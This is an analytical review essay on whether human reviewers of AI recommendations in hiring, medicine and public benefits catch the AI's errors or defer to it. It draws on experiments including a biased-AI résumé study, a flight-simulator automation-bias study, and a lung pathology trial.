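# Human review of AI recommendations in high-stakes screening: do reviewers catch errors or follow the machine?

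## What a human reviewer is supposed to do

In human review of AI recommendations, a person approves or changes what an AI system proposes before the proposal affects anyone. Employers, hospitals, courts and public agencies use AI to sort job applicants, medical scans, defendants and benefit claims, and they rely on a reviewer to catch its mistakes. Sometimes the law requires human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

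*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gave several hundred online participants the task of a recruiter choosing three people to interview from five résumés for one job. Beside each résumé was a simulated AI verdict, either recommended or not recommended. Participants had four minutes to decide, after which the résumés disappeared and they had to submit their choices. The researchers set this limit to allow about a minute for each qualified candidate, in line with the pace of real résumé screening.

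The recruiter is screening, which means sorting many cases into those that pass to the next stage and those that do not. The AI's verdict is a recommendation, though a recommendation can also be a score or a rank. If she invites someone the AI recommended against, or drops someone it recommended, she overrides it. She is a "human in the loop" because nothing happens to the candidates until she has approved or changed the AI's output.

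Writers use the term "human in the loop" loosely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply it to any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend it to people who label data or give feedback. For screening, the useful sense is the narrow one, a person who must approve the output. Such people are common in hiring. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Resume Builder figure that only 21 percent of companies reject applicants without human review. The figure doesn't show how closely the reviewers at the other companies look.

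### Who decides first

The recruiter could instead choose her three candidates from the résumés alone, then see the AI's choices and have a chance to reconsider, so that the AI serves as a check on her. *From Evidence to Decision*, a 2024 paper on decision support, calls it "human-first" when the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation.

In the "AI-first" order, the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation from the start and decides whether to accept it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give a medical example: an AI selects possible participants for a clinical trial, and a researcher reviews the selection, considering each patient's general health, history and other medication. This arrangement, in which the AI recommends and the person decides, is the main subject here because organisations that use it count on the reviewer to stop the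 AI's mistakes before they do harm. It also gives the reviewer a fairly limited role. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the AI effectively makes the choice, and the human only approves or dismisses it.

Finally, the AI can decide alone, with people stepping in only when somebody appeals. Michigan's unemployment agency came close to this with its MIDAS system. According to Crootof and colleagues, MIDAS flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked and, if no answer came, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An appeals officer sees only contested cases, and a person who never read the questionnaire would struggle to contest a finding. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud, rather than only at the end of the process.

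In practice, whether an AI recommends or decides depends on how the reviewer behaves, even though these arrangements are easy to tell apart on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats a process as automated in effect if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Some authors call this "quasi-automation". Our recruiter would fit the description if she clicked through the three recommended names without reading, although her employer could still truthfully say that a human made every decision.

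### What the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely explain what they want that person to achieve. They list nine possible roles, including unflattering ones such as slowing the process down, preserving a job, or showing that someone took action.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors, as when the AI marks a qualified nurse as unqualified and the recruiter notices. Reviewers are also supposed to prevent discrimination, which is a different task because a recommendation can fit the data behind it and still reproduce a bias in those data. This task is harder to assign to a person, who may share the bias. A third purpose is to handle unusual cases. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That is true for nearly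 everyone, but a doctor who knows her patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions can correct for it.

For all of these purposes, one can count the decisions that the reviewer improved, although people will argue about what counts as a fair outcome or a justified exception. Counting works less well for two other purposes, giving someone responsibility and respecting the person judged.

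A hospital may want a named doctor behind every diagnosis, even if she seldom changes one. Evidence that she misses most of the AI's errors cannot settle whether the hospital should have someone who answers for its decisions, but it would matter if she missed them because she lacked the means to find them. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may legitimately bear responsibility when she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without these, she becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Like the front of a car in a crash, she absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, gives the usual philosophical test, which is that the person's actions must causally lead to the outcome and she must understand the situation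 well enough. Counting errors can help show whether a reviewer passes that test.

The strong form of the argument from respect holds that judging a person by machine treats her as an object, and that a human decision-maker avoids this simply by being human. Evidence about how many errors reviewers catch can neither support nor refute that claim. The weak form, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, values what the reviewer does for the person concerned, such as hearing her circumstances or letting her contest the result. Evidence about how reviewers behave does matter to this form, because a reviewer who only clicks "approve" has not heard the applicant, even if the recommendation was correct.

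### Bias, aversion and good advice

Reviewers can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to rely on the lack of one, when checking the case oneself would have shown that to be a mistake. The recruiter shows this bias if she invites a recommended candidate whose résumé plainly lacks a licence the job requires, or if she never reads a strong candidate's résumé because the AI did not flag him. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount correct advice because it comes from a machine. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), calls these attitudes blind acceptance and rejection on principle, and warns that either can lead a human to make an automated system's results worse.

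A reviewer can miss the AI's errors and still have good reasons for following its advice. Suppose the AI judges 90 of every 100 candidates correctly, and a recruiter working alone judges 80 correctly. If she cannot tell which ten the AI gets wrong, she will make the fewest mistakes by following it every time. She will then approve all ten of its mistakes, and an auditor who looked only at those cases would conclude that she approves recommendations without thinking.

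Researchers do not always distinguish between these things. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. By that definition, our sensible recruiter over-relies ten times in a hundred. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting over-reliance only when a person's first answer was right and she gave it up for the AI's wrong one. This is closer to automation bias, because a correct first answer is some evidence that she could have got the case right, though not proof. Her answer may have been a hunch that happened to be correct, which is weaker evidence than a check that would have exposed the error, and it is reasonable to drop a hunch in favour of an adviser with a better record.

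The term "aversion" needs the same care. A reviewer who rejects a correct recommendation may have misread the file or trusted her own judgment too much. We can call the rejection aversion in the strict sense only if we know she would have taken the same advice from a colleague.

### The argument in four premises

People who propose human review as a safeguard against error seldom write their argument out in full. It needs something like the following:

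1. The reviewer could judge the case well without the AI.
2. The reviewer still does so after seeing the recommendation.
3. The reviewer's overrides are right more often than wrong.
4. The reviewer has the time, information, authority and reason to override.

The conclusion is that the AI and the reviewer together will make fewer mistakes than the AI alone. If all mistakes count equally and some overrides occur, this follows from the third premise, because review removes more errors than it adds when most overrides are right. The other premises give reasons to expect that overrides will be good, and frequent enough to make a difference. Frequency matters because a reviewer who makes one correct override a year satisfies the third premise but protects hardly anyone.

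The first premise is hard to reconcile with the reason for buying the AI. An organisation often installs such a system because it does the job better than its staff, then asks the staff to check that it is doing the job properly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in 1983, in a passage that EDPS quotes, and concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

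That goes too far for screening, because a recruiter who is no better than the AI overall can still help if she gets right some of the cases it gets wrong. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Working alone, she would correctly judge eight of the ten candidates the AI gets wrong. But if she and the AI learned from the same past hiring decisions, they may make the same mistakes, and she might correctly judge only one or two of the ten.

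Those eight are the ones she could catch if she judged each résumé independently of the AI's recommendation. The second premise is that she does. But she sees the recommendation before she has formed a view. Besides automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues warn of anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before reaching their own. The recommendation can also affect what she looks for, so that she reads one résumé for its strengths and another for its gaps. A competent recruiter can therefore fail to judge independently, and testing her skill without the AI would not reveal this. The human-first order is meant to make the premise true by having her commit to a judgment before the AI's recommendation can influence her.

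Even a competent, independent reviewer may not override the AI well. With the same figures, the recruiter would disagree with the AI on 26 of every 100 candidates. She would be right about eight of them and wrong about the other 18, because she also misjudges a fifth of the 90 candidates whom the AI judges correctly. If she overrode the AI at every disagreement, the number of correct decisions would fall from 90 to 80, the same as she achieves alone. If she overrode it only where she had solid grounds, say ten times with seven of the ten right, the total would rise to 94. The third premise therefore requires a reviewer to know when her own judgment deserves more weight than the AI's, which is a separate skill from judging résumés.

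Counting right and wrong overrides also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often are not. If a doctor wrongly overrides an AI's all-clear on a scan, the patient has an unnecessary further test. If the doctor wrongly overrides its warning, a cancer may go untreated. When the harms differ this much, a reviewer could do more good than harm even if most of her overrides were wrong, or more harm than good even if most were right.

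The fourth premise concerns the reviewer's working conditions more than her mind. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four related conditions. The overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to act well), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. How much power is enough varies. For an AI that assesses university applications, they suggest, the reviewer may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the supplier. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", as does an office that ignores her reports.

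EDPS points out that an operator with formal authority to override a system may still hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. Following the system is safer for her, since she can partly blame it for a wrong recommendation but is solely responsible for a wrong override. Reviewers may also have little reason to check carefully. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to EDPS, management set targets that rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

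Human review is usually called meaningful when the reviewer has the ability, information, time and authority to change the outcome, rather than just formally signing off on it. EDPS goes further and counts human involvement as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. Under the usual definition, a meaningful review can still make the results worse, and only a comparison of decisions made with and without the AI can show whether it does.

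## Why agreement with the AI proves little without a no-AI comparison

The easiest measure of human review is the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the reviewer's final decision matches the AI's recommendation, whether or not the AI was right. An employer can calculate it from a log of recommendations and final decisions. The override rate is the remaining share. Neither rate is a reliable test of oversight. Agreement of 99 percent may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but a careful reviewer of an excellent AI would also hardly ever override it. A steady number of overrides does not prove that reviewers are paying attention, because a careless reviewer can override at random.

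Two other measures account for who was right. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations on which the reviewer still decides correctly. The false override rate is the share of the AI's correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. An auditor needs both because, in pass/fail screening, a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate.

Both also require an independent record of the right answer. A hospital can often get one from later tests, but an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. This difficulty helps explain the appeal of the agreement rate.

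### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an AI screens 100 files, each of which should either pass or fail, and gets 20 wrong. One group of reviewers judges the files without the AI's recommendations, and a comparable group judges them with the recommendations.

| | Reviewers without the AI | Reviewers shown the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 files the AI gets wrong | 14 right | 6 right |
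| 80 files the AI gets right | 62 right | 76 right |
| All 100 files | 76 right | 82 right |

The reviewers who see the AI's recommendations agree with them on 90 files, of which both get 76 right and 14 wrong. They override the AI on the other ten, correctly six times and wrongly four times.

An auditor who knew only that reviewers agreed with the AI on 90 percent of files could conclude very little. The reviewers would have got 90 files right if all ten overrides had been correct, but only 70 if all ten had been wrong. Knowing the catch rate of 30 percent would help, but the auditor still could not tell whether the AI contributed to the 14 errors that got through. Those files may be so hard that the reviewers would have misjudged them without the AI.

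In the no-AI control group, comparable people who see no recommendation get 14 of the 20 files right, a catch rate of 70 percent. The other group makes eight fewer catches because it sees the AI's recommendation. To calculate a catch rate for people who never see the AI, researchers have to run the AI in the background and record what it would have recommended. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment.

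Even so, the reviewers who saw the AI did better overall, because it helped them on 14 of the files that it got right. The general rule is easy to write down. Let e be the AI's error rate, G the reviewers' gain in accuracy on cases the AI gets right, and L their loss in accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Then:

**change in accuracy = (1 − e) × G − e × L**

In the example, e is 0.2. G is 17.5 percentage points, the difference between 62 and 76 out of 80, and L is 40 points, the difference between 14 and 6 out of 20. The change is therefore 0.8 × 17.5 − 0.2 × 40 = 6 points, as in the table.

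So reviewers can be strongly biased towards the AI and still judge better with it than without it, provided the AI is right often enough. Given this gain and this loss, the AI would stop helping once its error rate passed about 30 percent. That assumes reviewers would treat a less accurate AI the same way, which they might not.

The formula, like a simple count of overrides, ignores how much harm each mistake does. If the AI's 20 errors were all cancers that it marked as clear, the same six-point rise would mean eight more missed cancers and 14 fewer mistakes on the other scans. A hospital could reasonably reject that trade.

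### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that produced much the same pattern. People did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions and some without, and the researchers compared how many mistakes each group made. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

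Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. A hundred times over eight short flights, an event such as a gauge moving into its red zone required them to press a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

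The aid failed to give an alert for six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others, which can lead to two kinds of error. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define an error of omission as failing to act when the aid gives no alert, and an error of commission as acting on the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these rates as 41 percent and 3 percent. The events were not too hard to notice, since students without the aid noticed nearly all of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65 percent.

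In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues write that participants without an automated aid outperformed those with it on a monitoring task. The results in the NASA report are more favorable to automation. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the scores were 88.7 with the aid and 83.7 without it.

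The formula shows how both can be true. The aid failed on 12 percent of events. It lowered students' accuracy on those events by about 52 points and raised it on the rest by about 13. (Skitka gives no separate score for unaided students on the six wrong-instruction events, but her totals imply that they got practically all of them right.) Weighted by how often each kind of event came up, the gain was 11.2 points and the loss was 6.2. If the students had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on one event in five, it would have given them no net benefit.

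This is good evidence that an automated aid can make people stop looking. It is weaker evidence about screening, because a gauge in its red zone is obvious to anyone who looks at it, while a recruiter can read a résumé carefully and still misjudge the candidate. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit.

Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning. Afterwards, the same pilots said on a questionnaire that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. An organisation therefore cannot replace a no-AI comparison with asking its reviewers how they treat the AI's recommendations.

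### Pathologists and a lung cancer model

Without its no-AI comparison, a recent medical trial would look worse than the simulator experiment. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested PulmoFoundation, a model that diagnoses lung disease from images of tissue slides. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou each diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once alone and once with the model's diagnosis on the screen. They had to decide, for example, whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from another organ.

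In a crossover trial like this one, every participant works under both conditions. Half of the pathologists began with the model and half without it, and they took a four-week break before switching. The trial produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2 percent without the model and 91.7 percent with it.

The model was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings. In 93 of these (77.5 percent), the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model. Guo and colleagues take the figure as a reason to design interfaces that help pathologists judge when to trust the model, but on its own it overstates automation bias. In 81 of the 93 readings, the same pathologist had also been wrong about the same case without the model. The pathologist had given up a correct diagnosis for the model's mistake in only 12.

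The published totals imply that the pathologists working alone were right in 28 to 30 percent of these 120 readings. With the model, they were right in 22 percent (26 readings). So the model did pull them towards its errors, but this explains only a fairly small part of their low catch rate. In the simulator, by contrast, the aid caused nearly all the missed events. The argument for human review first assumes that the reviewer can judge the case well without the AI. That assumption was the main problem for the pathologists, who tended to fail on the same slides as the model.

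The pathologists' overrides in the trial were also mostly mistakes. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, which made it right about 97.7 percent of the time, six points better than the pathologists who had its help. The totals imply that they rejected a correct diagnosis from the model about 340 times and replaced a wrong one with the right one 26 times. An administrator who saw only that they departed from the model in 7 percent of readings might have taken that as a good sign of independent judgment.

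I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, however, for several reasons. 

The 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each read by the same eight pathologists, who all work at one hospital. Guo and colleagues devised the classification of changed diagnoses after the fact. Six of the eight pathologists are co-authors, and one of them helped design the study and analyse the data, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the readers did not know the study's hypotheses. Some of the 12 changes for the worse may have been ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who reads the same slide twice, weeks apart, will sometimes give a different diagnosis even without AI.

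The pathologists also had less information than they would at work. They saw only slides with the standard stain, while the reference diagnoses could also be based on further stains and the patient's records. With that information, the pathologists might have caught more of the model's errors.

### Better than whom?

The pathologists did 8.5 points better with the model than without it, but six points worse than the model alone. Whether that counts as success depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to give its pathologists the model should compare their results with and without it. To find out whether the pathologists are a safeguard against the model's mistakes, it should compare pathologists using the model with the model alone. If it is free to use either or both, it should compare the combination with whichever does better alone.

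*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) showed how much the choice of comparison matters. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23.

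The shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as screening does. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the study mainly tested the AI-first arrangement.

The averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and their involvement made the results worse than the AI's own. They were good at identifying birds, and the combination outperformed both people and the AI alone.

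| Task | People alone | AI alone | People shown the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Simulated flight (Skitka) | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) | 83% | 98% | 92% |

People shown the AI do better than people alone at all four tasks, but they are clearly better than the AI alone only on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. This fits the third premise, which depends on that skill. If the hypothesis is right, asking staff to check a system that outperforms them, the irony Bainbridge described, is a real problem for human review.

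Most of those experiments used older predictive systems. The same three researchers have since built an automated review, in which AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the latest run, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

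The pattern held after the technology changed, which is fairly strong evidence that it is general, but the figures are not estimates for any particular screening job. The studies include creative work and differ widely in their results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. I am most struck that only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI working alone. The other results can show that people do better with AI, but not that human review improves on the AI's own performance.

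Comparing people who use the AI with people working alone is still useful where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. An agency in that position can only choose between people with the AI and people without it. It can learn from this comparison whether to use the AI, but not whether its reviewers protect against the AI's mistakes.

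### Reviewers change with use

Even a trial with a no-AI comparison may produce results that hold only for its first week, because reviewers can come to rely on the system too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn where it goes wrong. Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes into four effects.

Suppose a firm introduces an AI and after three months tests four comparable groups of recruiters on the same 100 files. Recruiters who have never used the AI get 76 right. Those who use it for the first time that day get 82. Of the two groups that have used it for all three months, one gets 74 with the AI and the other gets 72 without it.

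The immediate effect is the six-point gain from seeing the AI for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between long use and first use, here a loss of eight points. These add up to the global effect, a loss of two points, which is the change the firm should expect from adopting the AI compared with never having had it. The skilling effect compares recruiters who have just lost the AI with those who never had it. Here it is a loss of four points, so the recruiters have become worse at doing the job without the AI. A trial lasting one afternoon would have found only the six-point gain.

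The system can also cause harm at first that fades as reviewers learn to use it. The remedy would then be for reviewers to practice on realistic cases before using it on real ones. When an early benefit fades, researchers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether reviewers have started to accept all of the system's recommendations or ignore them all, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the reviewers.

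These effects are a problem for a common type of trial, in which researchers decide at random, case by case, whether the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation. The cases without the AI are not a clean control, because the people judging them have also been using the AI on other cases. If the firm in the example ran its trial this way, the unaided score could fall from 76 towards 72, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this design gives a biased estimate of the global effect whenever each additional exposure pushes results in the same direction. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure at all.

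They propose assigning reviewers, rather than cases, to work with or without the AI. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it on staggered dates. Researchers can then estimate all four effects by comparing the groups at each date. This design needs many reviewers, and each estimate is less precise because it uses only some of them. A firm that cares only about the global effect would do better to split its reviewers into two groups, one that always has the AI and one that never does.

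The pathology trial falls between these designs. Half of the pathologists did their unaided readings after working with the model, so anything they had learned or forgotten could have affected those readings. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the first period, before anyone had switched. Using the model multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.48 in that period, against 2.31 in the whole trial, so the order seems to have made little difference to overall accuracy. They could not run this check on the 12 abandoned diagnoses, because identifying them requires a pathologist's readings from both periods.

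Each period also lasted at most two weeks. Online experiments like the résumé study, with its four-minute decisions, are even shorter. They can show how people respond to recommendations from a system they have just started using, but a recruiter who has used the same system for a year may respond differently.

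## Hiring: what reviewers do with a biased recommendation

Discrimination in hiring often can't be detected in a single decision, whereas a later test can expose a wrong diagnosis that a pathologist accepted. Suppose two equally good candidates, one White and one Black, compete for a single interview slot. Inviting either is a correct decision. But if the same thing happens at 50 vacancies and the White candidate gets the slot every time, the decisions together show that the employer is treating the two groups differently, even though each one is defensible by itself.

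*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, lists unfairness to individual applicants and to groups among the risks of an AI that scores job interviews. The catch rate measures protection against errors about individuals, but it cannot measure protection against bias across cases, which can exist even when no single recommendation is wrong. To measure that, researchers have to compare how often each group passes with and without the AI's recommendations.

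### Six kinds of advice on similar résumés

Wilson and colleagues designed their résumé experiment to make this comparison. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had usable data from 528. Each participant filled four vacancies, choosing three of five candidates within four minutes. The vacancies came from 16 occupations. Half were high-status jobs paying $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status jobs paying $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper.

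All the candidates were men. Two were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), which the résumés indicated through names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT, asked 40 other people to rate them, and used the four for each job that were rated most similar in quality. The fifth résumé, an attention check, described experience for a different job, and the AI never recommended it.

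Participants saw some of six conditions. One had no AI. A neutral AI recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI favoured one group, either White candidates or the others, about three-quarters of the time. The researchers took that rate from three real language models, which they had used to rank the same work histories under different names.

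The table gives the estimated probability that a participant's selection was mostly White.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Neutral | 0.488 | 0.537 |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Severely favour White candidates | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Severely favour other candidates | 0.093 | 0.138 |

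Without AI recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. With a biased AI, their choices shifted toward the racial group it favored, even when this went against the stereotype that links White men with well-paid jobs. The effect of severe bias is clear for both kinds of job. The effect of moderate bias is less certain, since three of the eight comparisons with the neutral and no-AI conditions were not statistically significant.

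### What the 90 percent counts

Under severe bias, most of the chosen candidates came from the favoured group in around 90 percent of selections. The University of Washington's news story about the experiment was not quite accurate in saying that choices "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time".

The researchers discarded any trial in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate, so every selection they counted contains three of the four qualified men. Those three are either two White candidates and one other, or one White candidate and two others. When the AI recommends both White candidates and the participant accepts them, she has to fill the third place with one of the two qualified men the AI rejected, and her selection is mostly White whichever she picks. To avoid a mostly White selection, she would have to drop one of the men the AI recommended and take both of those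 it rejected.

Each candidate's chance of selection is easier to interpret and can be calculated from the published probabilities. For high-status jobs, each qualified man had about a 75 percent chance without the AI, whatever his race. When the AI severely favoured White candidates, that chance rose to 95 percent for each White man and fell to 55 percent for each man of another race.

This change is smaller than "90 percent" suggests, but still large. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines that a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the comparison group's. Here the ratio is 58 percent, and it could not have gone below 50 percent because participants had to choose at least one man from each group.

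An override log would have been misleading about these reviewers. For every vacancy, they had three places to fill but only two recommendations, so they had to reverse at least one of the AI's two rejections of qualified men.

It is also hard to say what any one participant did wrong. The four candidates were about equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. This was not automation bias in the strict sense, because checking the résumés would not have shown the recommendation to be mistaken. Although following the AI was reasonable for any single vacancy, the choices were discriminatory when taken together.

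### How far the result carries

The participants were not recruiters. Asked about their experience, they most often said they had done a small amount of hiring or managing, and they earned a flat $8.65 whatever they chose. A recruiter who has to work with the people she selects has more reason to read carefully. Her candidates also usually differ in quality, so she can weigh a biased recommendation against those differences in the résumés. The experiment deliberately used candidates who were close in quality, and its results are best read as applying to that case.

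The AI was simulated, and participants encountered it only three times. They always did the trial without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between that trial and the rest, but not much, because the neutral and biased recommendations came in random order, and for high-status jobs the neutral ones gave almost exactly the same result as no AI.

The exclusions limit what the experiment shows about human review in general. Of 2,300 trials, the researchers dropped 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified man and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants, leaving 1,526. The 345 were the only trials with a clear mistake about an individual, so the published results do not show whether the AI made such mistakes more or less common.

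To test a possible remedy, Wilson and colleagues had half of the participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés and the other half take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and faces into paired categories, here race and social status. Employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias. The University of Washington reported that bias dropped 13 percent among those who took the test first.

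The evidence is weak for the paper's claim that taking the test first made participants more resistant to a biased AI. The test did change how they treated high-status jobs relative to low-status ones, and that interaction was statistically significant, but none of the pairwise comparisons that would show where the change occurred was significant. The 13 percent figure describes a trend towards choosing Black candidates for high-status jobs across all conditions, including the one without AI. Wilson and colleagues report no significant interaction in which the test altered the response to the AI's recommendations. The test may have made people slightly less inclined to follow stereotypes.

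Scepticism did not reliably protect participants either. They rated the quality of the recommendations and how important these had been to their decisions. Among those who rated the quality as poor, the probability of a mostly White selection for high-status jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI severely favoured the other candidates. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, the probability shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49 points when the bias contradicted it. Perhaps they recognised only the familiar bias. The analysis was exploratory, though, and participants gave these ratings after making their choices, so the difference needs a separate test.

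### Professionals who had been warned

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experienced staff who know that an AI discriminates do better. The study, from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do as many sums as they could in five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to repay. Human resources professionals then chose which of these people to hire for the sums, and bankers chose which to lend to. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence that stood in for an interview. The professionals' pay depended partly on how well an applicant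 they chose had done.

The experiment had a control group of 460 people with no AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, a clearer warning than most recruiters could expect.

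Whether the AI was fair or discriminatory made no detectable difference to how often participants followed its advice. They did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the two grades were far apart, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, the two groups rated their AIs as equally fair.

The discriminatory AI still affected who was chosen. Italian applicants did worse when participants used it than when they decided alone, and the change was larger among Italian participants. Without an AI, participants tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers' conference paper, describes the generic AI as turning this preference into discrimination against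 women. The fuller analysis in their report shows a reversal among male participants, but overall only a weaker preference for women.

Advice that people follow so loosely can have this effect because its bias always runs in the same direction. Participants depart from it for many different reasons, and those departures partly cancel out over thousands of choices. If an AI lowers an Italian's chance against an equally good German from 50 to 45 percent, 50 fewer Italians get the job in every 1,000 such choices. Few of the people choosing would notice the influence. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers have removed a bias.

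The overrides also did not improve the quality of the choices. Human resources professionals working alone picked applicants who had done 59.1 sums on average, which was no better than picking at random. With either AI, the average was 59.9. If they had followed every recommendation, it would have been 61.2 with the fair AI and 64.8 with the discriminatory one. These two figures are probably too high, because the researchers did not test the models on new data. Even so, the professionals seem to have rejected useful advice without managing to reject the discriminatory part.

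Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but they had no comparison group that received the same grades from a human adviser. The task was also unlike the professionals' usual work. Personnel staff do not learn to predict how well a stranger will do at arithmetic from characteristics such as income, and participants objected to having to judge by these characteristics. The finding that they chose no better than chance should not be applied to recruiters reading real applications.

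The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers afterwards about the reasons for such decisions. Participants generally saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German banker asked whose perspective he was supposed to take, and answered that a bank "is there to make money, not to help people". Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

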